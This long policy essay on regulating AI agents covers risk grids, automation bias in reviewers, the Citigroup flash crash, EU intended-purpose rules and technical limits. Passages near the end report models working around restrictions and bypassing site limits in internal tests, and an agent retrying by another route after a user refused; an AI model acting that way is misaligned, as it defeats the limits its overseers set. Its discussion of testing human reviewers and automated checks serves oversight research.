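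### Disputed grades and mixed agents

A grade is easier to dispute than a simple classification. Under the EU trading rules, a firm's records will usually show whether an algorithm set part of an order. But to place a chatbot on the FDA's grid, the company and the reviewer have to agree on how strongly its wording influences users, who those users will be, how a typical conversation will develop and what the worst plausible mistake would be. A large company can pay consultants to argue for a lower grade, while a small one may accept a higher one or give up on the product.

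There are also few past decisions to compare with. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, although UpDoc announced such an authorisation in June. Grades should become more predictable as the agency decides real cases, but the first companies will face most of the uncertainty. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the same outlet that many companies are sticking to products outside the FDA's rules for now because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

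Agents are also hard to grade because one agent can occupy several positions at once. A medical agent might summarise a patient's record, recommend a drug and send the prescription within a minute. If the FDA graded the whole agent by its riskiest function, the company would need strong evidence even for the summaries. If the FDA graded each function separately, it could miss an error that carries from one function to the next. For example, if the summary left out an allergy, the agent could recommend and prescribe a dangerous drug. The agency asks how chains of linked actions should affect its requirements but doesn't propose an answer.

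For a general agent, even listing the functions is hard. A tool that sends email could deliver a dinner invitation or an instruction to stop taking a blood thinner, so its position on the consequences axis depends on the message. An organisation could grade each action as it comes up, but it would probably need software to do the grading, and that software could make mistakes too.

A bright line is not necessarily better overall. It is easy to apply because it ignores most of what determines the risk. A reasonable compromise is for regulators to use a grid when they write the rules, then turn the results into fixed categories that companies can apply without dispute. The international medical framework did roughly this in 2014, with a table that fits on half a page. Some products will be misclassified under this approach.

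A grid also doesn't cover products outside the regulator's oversight. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. A general chatbot would therefore have no grade, even if it gave the same advice about chest pain as a medical app. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA would first have to decide which chatbots are devices, and Covington notes that the discussion paper leaves that question open.

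### Which schemes have legal force

The FDA says the paper containing its grid is neither draft nor final guidance and isn't meant to propose any change of policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Lenz thinks that the ideas for evaluating products before sale mostly fit existing processes, but that the monitoring ideas may need new powers.

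Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance only years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy through individual decisions. In 2020 it accepted the first plans that let companies update AI devices without a new application, well before Congress authorised such plans. The grid could affect companies in the same way if reviewers use it informally to decide what evidence to request.

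Singapore's framework is voluntary, and the traffic-light system is an academic proposal. Autonomy scales also have no legal force unless a legislature gives it to them. California, for example, requires a permit for vehicles at level 3 or above on an engineering scale of autonomy.

Among graded schemes for software that advises, the EU's medical device rules come closest to a binding version of these proposals. Rule 11 already sets stricter requirements for a chest pain program than for one that deals with rashes. The rule grades consequences but largely leaves out independence, so a program that advises a doctor can be in the same class as one that treats the patient on its own.

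## Does human approval turn an action back into advice?

The US medical exemption depends on a professional who can judge a recommendation for herself. In the EU, ESMA says that a trader's approval doesn't stop an order from being algorithmic, and under the draft guidelines on the AI Act, a reviewer doesn't change what a system is for. If an agent prepares a payment and a person clicks "approve", the agent may only have given advice by the reasoning behind the US exemption, but the approval changes very little by the European reasoning.

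Part of this disagreement is about definitions, which experiments can't settle. But exempting advice makes sense only if people refuse bad proposals, and researchers can measure how often they do. ESMA acknowledges that many firms rely on human intervention to control their trading risks, so the European position doesn't depend on approval being useless.

### What a reviewer can add

The protection human approval provides depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. In a hypothetical case, an agent makes 200 proposals and 2% of them, or four, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors lets 0.8 through on average, while one who catches 20% lets through 3.2, four times as many.

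If neither rejects a good proposal, the first approves 98.4% of the 200 proposals and the second 99.6%. A regulator who saw only these approval rates could easily miss the difference.

Review also does harm when people reject good proposals. If the first reviewer rejects 5% of the 196 good ones, she loses about ten of them while stopping three errors. That is worthwhile if the errors are fatal drug doses, but not if they are misfiled invoices.

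### Doctors who follow wrong advice

The most direct way to test reviewers is to put mistakes in the advice deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, so their training and freedom to ignore the software didn't fully protect them from its errors.

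Experience doesn't fully protect reviewers either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Few hospitals would keep software that was wrong so often, so these numbers probably overstate the problem in practice.

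*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure for pathologists, who abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure can't be compared directly with the mammogram results because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. The advice also led the pathologists to correct 29 wrong judgements. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

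#### When the software shows its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the FDA's condition that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

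With CORA's help, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But the sources also made bad advice more persuasive. When doctors had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

Based on the published counts, CORA alone would have done better than the doctors who had the final say. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong one in 67 decisions where it was right.

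An exam question is a hard test for a reviewer because she can't examine the patient or ask for information that the software doesn't have. Even so, the result raises a concern about the medical exemption, because a doctor who can see the sources may be better at diagnosis overall but worse at resisting the errors that the exemption depends on her to catch.

Other trials also suggest that adding a doctor to a model doesn't automatically improve the results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials published between 2024 and 2026, none of which showed that doctors using a language model clearly outperformed the model alone. It also cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the effect of biased AI recommendations on clinicians.

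The evidence from working clinics is less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers checked whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, and found that the notes of doctors who had its help were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show how many the doctors would have caught.

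### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital software that warns doctors about drugs often has the opposite problem, because doctors ignore the warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one large academic hospital, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92% of these alerts as clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew and redesigned the system.

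Many overrides are sensible. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might make a common type of painkiller risky. In all but 37 of those overrides, the patient had taken such a drug before, so the doctor may have known that it suited them. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again.

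Sensible overrides can become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can lead doctors to dismiss alerts automatically, including important ones.

A doctor who rejects nine alerts in ten may not be exercising much independent judgement, because dismissing a warning to stop is the fastest way back to work. When an agent requests permission to continue, the fastest way back to work is to approve it. So neither a high rejection rate for alerts nor a high approval rate for agents' requests is proof of how carefully someone reviewed them.

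### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents provide the most data on approval, because some of them ask permission many times an hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so even a very careful user could approve that many.

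Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the illustration with four errors, a reviewer who caught 13.6% would miss about 3.5 on average, and one who caught 5% would miss 3.8.

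The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands and missed only six that a tester refused. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve every command would therefore have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

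Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

#### Switching approval off

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

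Anthropic described this as growing trust. Interviews with software workers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may instead reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent keep trying by another route, and was unsure whether it still respected the limit. But experienced users do still supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt the agent more often than beginners do when something looks unusual.

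Users also can't judge some approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the code inside it. The study collected only cases that ended badly, so it can't show how often review prevented damage.

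*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of commercial agents with the research literature, concludes that users often have to choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they can barely control. A regulator may therefore find that a product sold as requiring the user to approve each action is no longer used that way a month later.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

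The mistaken Citigroup trade behind the Nordic flash crash shows how an experienced professional can approve something absurd. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a London trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares on the morning of 2 May 2022. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, and the software created orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

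The trader did check the size. One field on the screen should have shown about $444 billion, but a price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one. The field displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader could override the soft warnings or cancel everything, and chose to override them. One of these warnings was about the basket's total value, but it didn't give the amount because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

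| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader approved the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| The trading system rejected part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system began part of it, then suspended it | 242 | $163 billion |
| Shares actually sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

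A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two UK regulators fined it almost £62 million in total. One of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), supervises the soundness of banks. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) criticised pop-ups that traders could easily click through. Citigroup's London desk lacked the hard block on a basket's total value that its New York desk had. The other regulator, the FCA, concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident.

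The trader responding to the pop-ups had the same job as a person approving an agent's action, which is to check what the software is about to do and stop it if it is wrong. The software didn't propose this trade, though, so the case isn't a direct test of how people review a machine's ideas. Automatic limits stopped most of the order, but the human checks didn't stop any of it before it reached the market.

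At 09:07, 11 minutes after sending the order, the trader opened a separate risk system, expecting to see a position of about $1.1 billion. It instead showed a short position of $800 million that was growing fast. The trader found the error and cancelled the order about three minutes later. Two monitoring teams had failed to raise the alarm in time. The trader had missed the error while confirming the order but spotted it quickly in figures from another source.

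### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly can't provide that oversight. Green also found that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because agencies and vendors can point to the human reviewer as reassurance and avoid responsibility for the harm.

Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan democratically before the agency could go ahead. Some public bodies might find this slow, but an agency should check whether oversight works before it buys the software, because afterwards it has little interest in learning that its reviewers don't catch mistakes.

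Policymakers haven't generally followed that advice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI.

Supporters of human oversight reply that its quality depends on how an organisation sets it up. CDT's *Humans in the Loop* (2025), a brief on government benefits and other public services, treats review as one of several safeguards and recommends good practices for it, but notes that research on what works is scarce. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a reviewer must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the system and the situation, be in a fit state to act deliberately, and want to reduce the risk.

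These conditions answer Green only in part. They help explain why some reviewers fail. The Citigroup trader, for example, had full power to cancel the order but a misleading picture of it. However, the conditions don't show that an ordinary employer will meet all four. Green is therefore still right to demand evidence, although the claim that people can't review algorithms is too broad.

### Where review has worked

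The best evidence against that broad claim comes from a randomised trial in child protection with 4,681 participants (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). In the US county where the trial ran, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult an algorithm that used past records to score a child's risk of entering foster care from 1 to 20.

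Children in the group with the algorithm had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall. The workers consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions but didn't follow it mechanically. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the workers did with its help. They couldn't test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

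The social workers had several advantages over someone approving shell commands. They read the new allegation, which the algorithm didn't use. They discussed each case with colleagues, and nobody expected them to agree with the score. They had only minutes to decide, but most people spend far less time on a pop-up.

People also take more care over a few important decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but 3% of its requests to run a command. Some may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contained a mistake, but the rejections show that the same people will push back when the question is worth their attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent on manipulative websites almost always checked its work when it asked them to confirm a step such as placing an order.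 But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the manipulation around it.

Better displays can help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when reading a long record of an agent's steps, and that a redesigned display helped them find errors faster. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with serious errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the improvement came partly from more software, because the three other models gave these doctors a second opinion.

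Reserving firm stops for the most serious cases seems to help as well. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and mandatory alerts stopped 97%.

People can also exercise judgement outside an approval step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers set limits beforehand, plan the task with the agent, watch it work and review the results afterwards. For reversible work such as editing a draft, a thorough review at the end may be more useful than 50 approvals along the way.

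### How a regulator could test an approval step

A regulator could assess whether a company's reviewers are doing their job by asking for a few measurements, though each has limits.

The rejection rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it means little unless the regulator also knows how often the software is wrong. If users reject 1% of an agent's proposals when 10% are bad, they are approving at least nine in ten of the bad ones. If only 1% are bad, they may be rejecting all of them.

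The time spent on each item can show that review didn't happen. Someone who approves 200 proposals in 15 minutes spends less than five seconds on each, which isn't enough to read a contract. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, because they may have been doing something else. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising agents, researchers recorded participants' gaze and physiological signals as well as their clicks. Their preliminary interviews suggested that people may not notice when their own attention lapses, so asking reviewers whether they checked properly isn't a reliable alternative.

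**Planted errors** are the most informative, because they measure the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. The company would occasionally show the reviewer a wrong proposal and make sure approving it had no effect. Anthropic did this by changing only the text on the screen. The errors should resemble the software's real mistakes, since a reviewer who spots a command to delete everything may still miss a wrong digit in a bank account number. They should also appear late in long sessions, when Anthropic's testers did worst.

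The test needs enough errors to estimate the reviewers' catch rate reliably. If they catch 80 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between about 72% and 88%, but if they catch eight out of ten, it could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all. At an error rate of 2%, it would take 5,000 proposals to get 100 natural errors, and somebody would still have to find the ones the reviewers missed.

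A trial over several months could settle much of the factual dispute. Suppose a company uses an agent to issue refunds. It randomly assigns some teams to approve each refund and lets the agent act alone in the others, within the same fixed limits. It also plants errors to test the reviewers. If they still catch about 80% of these errors in the sixth month and reject few good refunds, approval works as an exemption for advice assumes. If they catch 10%, the approved agent is almost as independent as the unapproved one, and a regulator would have little reason to treat it more leniently. A result near 50% would justify giving the company credit for a useful safeguard, but hardly an exemption.

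Even the good result wouldn't show that ESMA's definition is wrong. Four errors in 200 would still fall only to 0.8 on average, and an error that gets through could be an order for $196 billion. Approval can justify less testing or lighter paperwork where reviewers have been shown to catch mistakes, but it is a poor reason to remove hard limits, which still work when reviewers miss a mistake.

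## Can a general agent be held to a stated purpose?

Medical device rules, vehicle law and the EU AI Act all depend on someone knowing what a product is for. The FDA's criteria concern what the developer intends software to do, a self-driving feature has an operational design domain, and the AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. This approach works well for a product like UpDoc's insulin software, which calculates doses by a fixed protocol that anyone can test.

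A general agent has no stated purpose until someone gives it one. Suppose a company sells an agent for "everyday office work" to a furniture maker. On Monday the agent reconciles invoices, and on Tuesday a manager asks it to rank applicants for a warehouse job, which is a use on the AI Act's high-risk list. The product is the same on both days, so a regulator has to decide whether the company sold a recruitment tool.

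### The draft EU rule on broadly marketed systems

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would determine a system's intended purpose from the provider's own materials. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the whole system as high-risk. This would apply particularly to uses that are feasible and "reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do.

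A disclaimer fails if the marketing contradicts it. For example, the agent's terms of service might forbid using it for hiring, while a video on the provider's website shows the agent picking the best five CVs from a folder. To exclude hiring, the provider would have to state the limit clearly and concretely in everything from the contract to the technical documentation.

Many providers would have to change their marketing or accept the high-risk requirements. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls the rule effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment and other sensitive work. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the rule as a "very significant expansion" that could cover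 chatbots and agents.

The best argument for the rule is that a provider shouldn't profit from promising that its agent can do anything while disclaiming the tasks that the law regulates. Customers are more likely to see the video than the terms of service. The Act already counts advertising towards a system's intended purpose, so there is a sound legal basis for ignoring a disclaimer that the advertising contradicts.

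The case is weaker when the provider has said nothing about hiring. An advertisement for "any office task" arguably includes hiring, but the provider may never have considered that use or tested the agent for it.

#### The industry objection

BSA, which represents business software companies, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the rule replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability. It says that no provider could technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general system, because such a system can serve so many purposes, and that nearly every general system would therefore become high-risk.

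This overstates what the Commission is asking for. The draft rule concerns how a provider presents and limits its product, and doesn't expressly require the provider to make a forbidden use impossible. A provider that consistently excluded hiring could keep it outside the agent's intended purpose even if the agent could rank applicants.

BSA's objection to the words "reasonably foreseeable" is stronger, because the Act already has a separate category for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. DIHK, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, also wants the Commission to distinguish intended purpose from foreseeable misuse more clearly. BSA would delete the reference to foreseeable uses from the rule. That would weaken the rule only slightly, because the Commission could still hold providers to their own marketing.

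BSA's response to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), also asks for examples of contract terms that would be enough to exclude high-risk uses. The request is reasonable, since a provider that wants to comply can't tell whether one sentence in a usage policy is enough or whether every advertisement needs a warning.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk can take on the provider's duties. If an agent's provider has properly excluded hiring from its intended purpose, a furniture maker whose manager uses the agent to rank job applicants may therefore become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though another company built it.

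The result depends on materials the furniture maker didn't write. If the provider advertised the agent for recruitment, hiring was already part of the agent's purpose, so the furniture maker hasn't changed that purpose and remains a deployer, with lighter duties. A provider that excludes hiring more carefully therefore shifts more of the burden to a customer who ignores the exclusion or never reads it.

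BSA thinks this is the right outcome because the customer chose the use and the provider may not be able to see it. That is persuasive for a large employer that builds a recruitment service on a general agent, but less so for a manager who types one request into a product the company already pays for. A small business can't easily test a model for bias, and it may not know that it has become a provider. A warning from the agent when the manager uploads the CVs would probably help more than a clause in the contract.

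It is also unclear how much use counts as a change of purpose. BSA says any high-risk use by a customer is enough. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group that wants a broader high-risk category in several areas, has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes on a provider's responsibilities. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

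### What the companies' own policies exclude

None of the usage policies of three leading AI companies excludes finance, health or hiring altogether. They mostly allow these sensitive uses on condition that a person is involved. The policies are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November; Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November; and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

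| Company | What the policy covers in finance, health and hiring | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated actions, decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's important interests | Human review |
| Anthropic | Recommending specific investments, diagnosing or changing treatment, and screening or ranking job candidates | A qualified person reviews the recommendation, and the person affected is told that AI produced it |
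| Google | Automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights | Human supervision |

OpenAI also bars customers from building tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It separately bans evaluating people by their personal traits, which could rule out some ways of scoring job candidates.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) required human review of automated high-stakes "decisions". The company now refers to high-stakes "actions" and mentions transactions and submissions. The new wording suits agents better, because an agent that submits a mortgage application with the wrong income has taken a serious step even if a bank makes the lending decision.

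Anthropic focuses on the recommendation. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that Claude has taken on longer and more independent work, and that the company wanted to clarify its requirements in areas such as health and finance. Those requirements don't apply to an agent "carrying out a decision a person has already made". If a saver chooses a fund and tells the agent to buy it, nobody else has to review the purchase. OpenAI's policy might require human review of the purchase, though the saver's own instruction could arguably count as that review.

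These policies would probably not count as exclusions under the draft EU rule. A policy that lets customers rank job candidates with human review still permits that use, and the Commission doesn't think human review changes what a system is for. Unless the companies have narrower terms for the EU, a general agent sold under such a policy could be high-risk there.

A company could ban the listed uses, but it would have to decide whether to enforce the ban. Anthropic monitors for violations and can suspend an account. To detect the furniture maker's request, though, the monitoring would have to distinguish a ranked list of applicants from the thousands of other lists that office workers ask for.

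### Technical limits in place of a purpose

A provider or customer can also limit what an agent is able to do. Some limits work outside the model. For instance, a bank can reject any payment above a cap, regardless of how the agent came to request it. Other limits rely on the model to recognise and refuse requests that are out of scope.

| Limit | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
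| Limited tools and credentials | An agent with a read-only login can't change the records through that login | What the agent concludes from the records |
| Spending cap | Payments from the account stay below a set total | Contracts that cost nothing on the day |
| List of permitted sites | The agent connects directly only to listed addresses | Everything the agent can do on those sites |
| Refusal outside scope | No certainty, only a measured failure rate | Requests that the model doesn't recognise as out of scope |

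A read-only login prevents one kind of damage. An agent that can see the furniture maker's accounts but not edit them can't delete an invoice, even if it misunderstands an instruction. But it can still wrongly tell the manager that a customer has paid.

A spending cap lets a customer calculate the worst loss in advance. If an agent can spend up to £500 a day and the customer checks the account once a week, it can lose at most £3,500 between checks. Like the limits on trading orders, the cap has to cover the running total. It limits spending only from the account it applies to, so the household's agent could still sign a two-year electricity contract at £90 a month, a commitment of £2,160, without making any payment that day.

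A list of permitted sites does not restrict what an agent can do on each site. An agent that needs a bank's website to check balances, for example, may also be able to transfer money there. The list therefore works better with a login that the bank itself has restricted.

Testing can estimate how often a model refuses out-of-scope requests, but it can't guarantee refusal. If a model declines 99% of them, about ten in 1,000 still get through. Even a model that declined all 300 requests in a test might fail nearly 1% of the time, because 300 trials are too few to rule out a rate that low. A hiring manager might also ask the agent to "put the strongest documents first" without mentioning hiring, so the agent may not recognize the request as out of scope.

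The other limits are guarantees only if they have no gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that the company's models had sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

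For dangerous physical equipment, Anthropic's policy requires the equipment or a separate controller to limit speed, force or dose independently of the model's output. A qualified person must also be able to stop the machine. The policy has no matching requirement for payments or access to files. Adding one would make sense where a mistake could cost someone their savings, since banks can already enforce a cap on payments.

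None of these limits restricts tasks by their purpose. To rank the warehouse applicants, the agent only has to read documents and write a list, which requires the same permissions as summarising 60 supplier brochures. A spending cap would apply equally to both tasks, and blocking access to documents would make the agent useless for office work.

### Regulating the use or the permissions

One answer is to apply the existing rules to each use as it arises. The agent would count as an ordinary office tool when it reconciled invoices and as a recruitment tool when it ranked applicants. This approach treats the furniture maker's agent like specialist recruitment software that does the same job, and it protects people from harmful advice as well as harmful actions.

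Somebody has to notice the change, which is difficult. The manager may not know the law, the provider may not see the documents, and the agent may start evaluating people halfway through a different task. Providers could monitor for regulated uses, but their software might then have to read a lot of private correspondence.

The alternative is to regulate an agent's permissions. An agent that can move money, delete records or send messages without asking would have to meet stricter requirements than one that can only read, even if nobody yet knew what its user would request. DIHK makes a related suggestion, asking the Commission to consider a system's autonomy when deciding whether the system is high-risk.

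Permissions have the advantage of being visible before the agent starts work. A regulator could ask a provider for its default settings, and could require banks to give agents separate logins with their own limits. Brokers' checks under the US market access rule work in a similar way. But users can widen permissions they find too restrictive, so the bank or another service that the user can't override would have to enforce the strictest limits.

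The choice depends partly on where the harm comes from. An incident register could help if it recorded the agent's task and permissions, because investigators could then check whether narrower permissions would have prevented the harm while still letting the agent do the task. Regulating permissions would be favoured if most serious cases involved mistaken payments and deleted files, and regulating uses if most involved unfair rankings or bad medical advice. The 290 reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* can't show which kind of harm is more common, because the researchers looked only for file damage.

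A regulator would also need to know whether providers can spot regulated uses. It could ask specialists to label a random sample of 10,000 agent sessions, with the users' consent, and compare the labels with the results of the provider's monitoring. Suppose the specialists found regulated uses in 200 sessions. If the monitoring had flagged 190 of them, rules based on use would be enforceable. If it had flagged only 60, most regulated uses would go unnoticed. To test rules based on permissions, the regulator could give agents tasks that they can't finish within their permissions and count how often they bypass those limits.

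Until such evidence exists, permissions are the better basis for rules on payments and deletions, because an outside limit can block those actions. They are a poor substitute for rules on hiring, credit or medical advice, where text alone can cause harm.

Some permissions make an agent's use fairly obvious, such as a login to a hospital's prescribing system or an employer's recruitment database. A regulator could apply the rules for that use when someone connects the agent. This would cover an employer that keeps applications in a recruitment database, but not the furniture maker's manager, who has 60 CVs in an ordinary email folder.

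## One assistant classified under every test

Suppose four people use the same general assistant. A woman in Manchester asks it to move £20,000 from her savings account into a fund. A man in Utah asks it to renew his blood-pressure prescription. A manager in Lyon asks it to rank 40 job applicants, and a woman in Bristol asks it to send a driverless car to collect her father from hospital. The provider advertises the assistant for "everything on your to-do list" and excludes none of these tasks.

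The assistant has three settings. On "suggest" it only says what it would do. On "one click" it prepares everything and waits for the user to approve. On "within limits" it acts by itself inside boundaries the user has set, such as a maximum sum.

The table shows how the rule governing each errand would probably classify the assistant. These classifications are inferences from the rules, not rulings, and a question mark means the answer is uncertain. The hiring row assumes that the European Commission adopts its draft guidelines on broadly marketed systems and that the high-risk rules apply. The car row assumes that Britain's new vehicle rules are fully in force.

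| Errand and rule | Suggest | One click | Within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move £20,000 into a fund (UK conduct rules) | Personal recommendation (?) | Personal recommendation, perhaps also arranging the purchase (?) | Management with discretion (?) |
| Renew a prescription (US device rules) | Device that advises a patient (?) | Device that acts, supervised only if a health professional clicks (?) | Device that acts autonomously (?) |
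| Rank 40 applicants (EU AI Act) | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Send a driverless car (Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act) | Not driving | Not driving | Not driving |

The question marks are mainly there because the assistant is general-purpose. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, and Covington reports that the FDA thinks some agentic systems may fall outside the device rules while others qualify, depending on what they do. An app built only to pick funds or renew prescriptions would be much easier to classify.

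### The fund: how much is left to choose

The three settings match three of the roles in the UK's Mills Review: the consultant, the approver and the observer. The Mills Review rates how well several sets of rules cope with each role. The boundary between advice and guidance becomes harder to apply once the software makes recommendations. It comes under pressure when the software prepares actions for approval, and may no longer match how people make decisions when the software acts alone. The rules that make named senior managers accountable hold up longer, becoming more complex to apply only when a person's role shrinks to approving.

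Little changes for the saver between "suggest" and "one click", because in both cases she is told that fund A would suit her and can say no. On "within limits", the assistant can buy fund A without asking her, so its provider starts to look like a manager with discretion.

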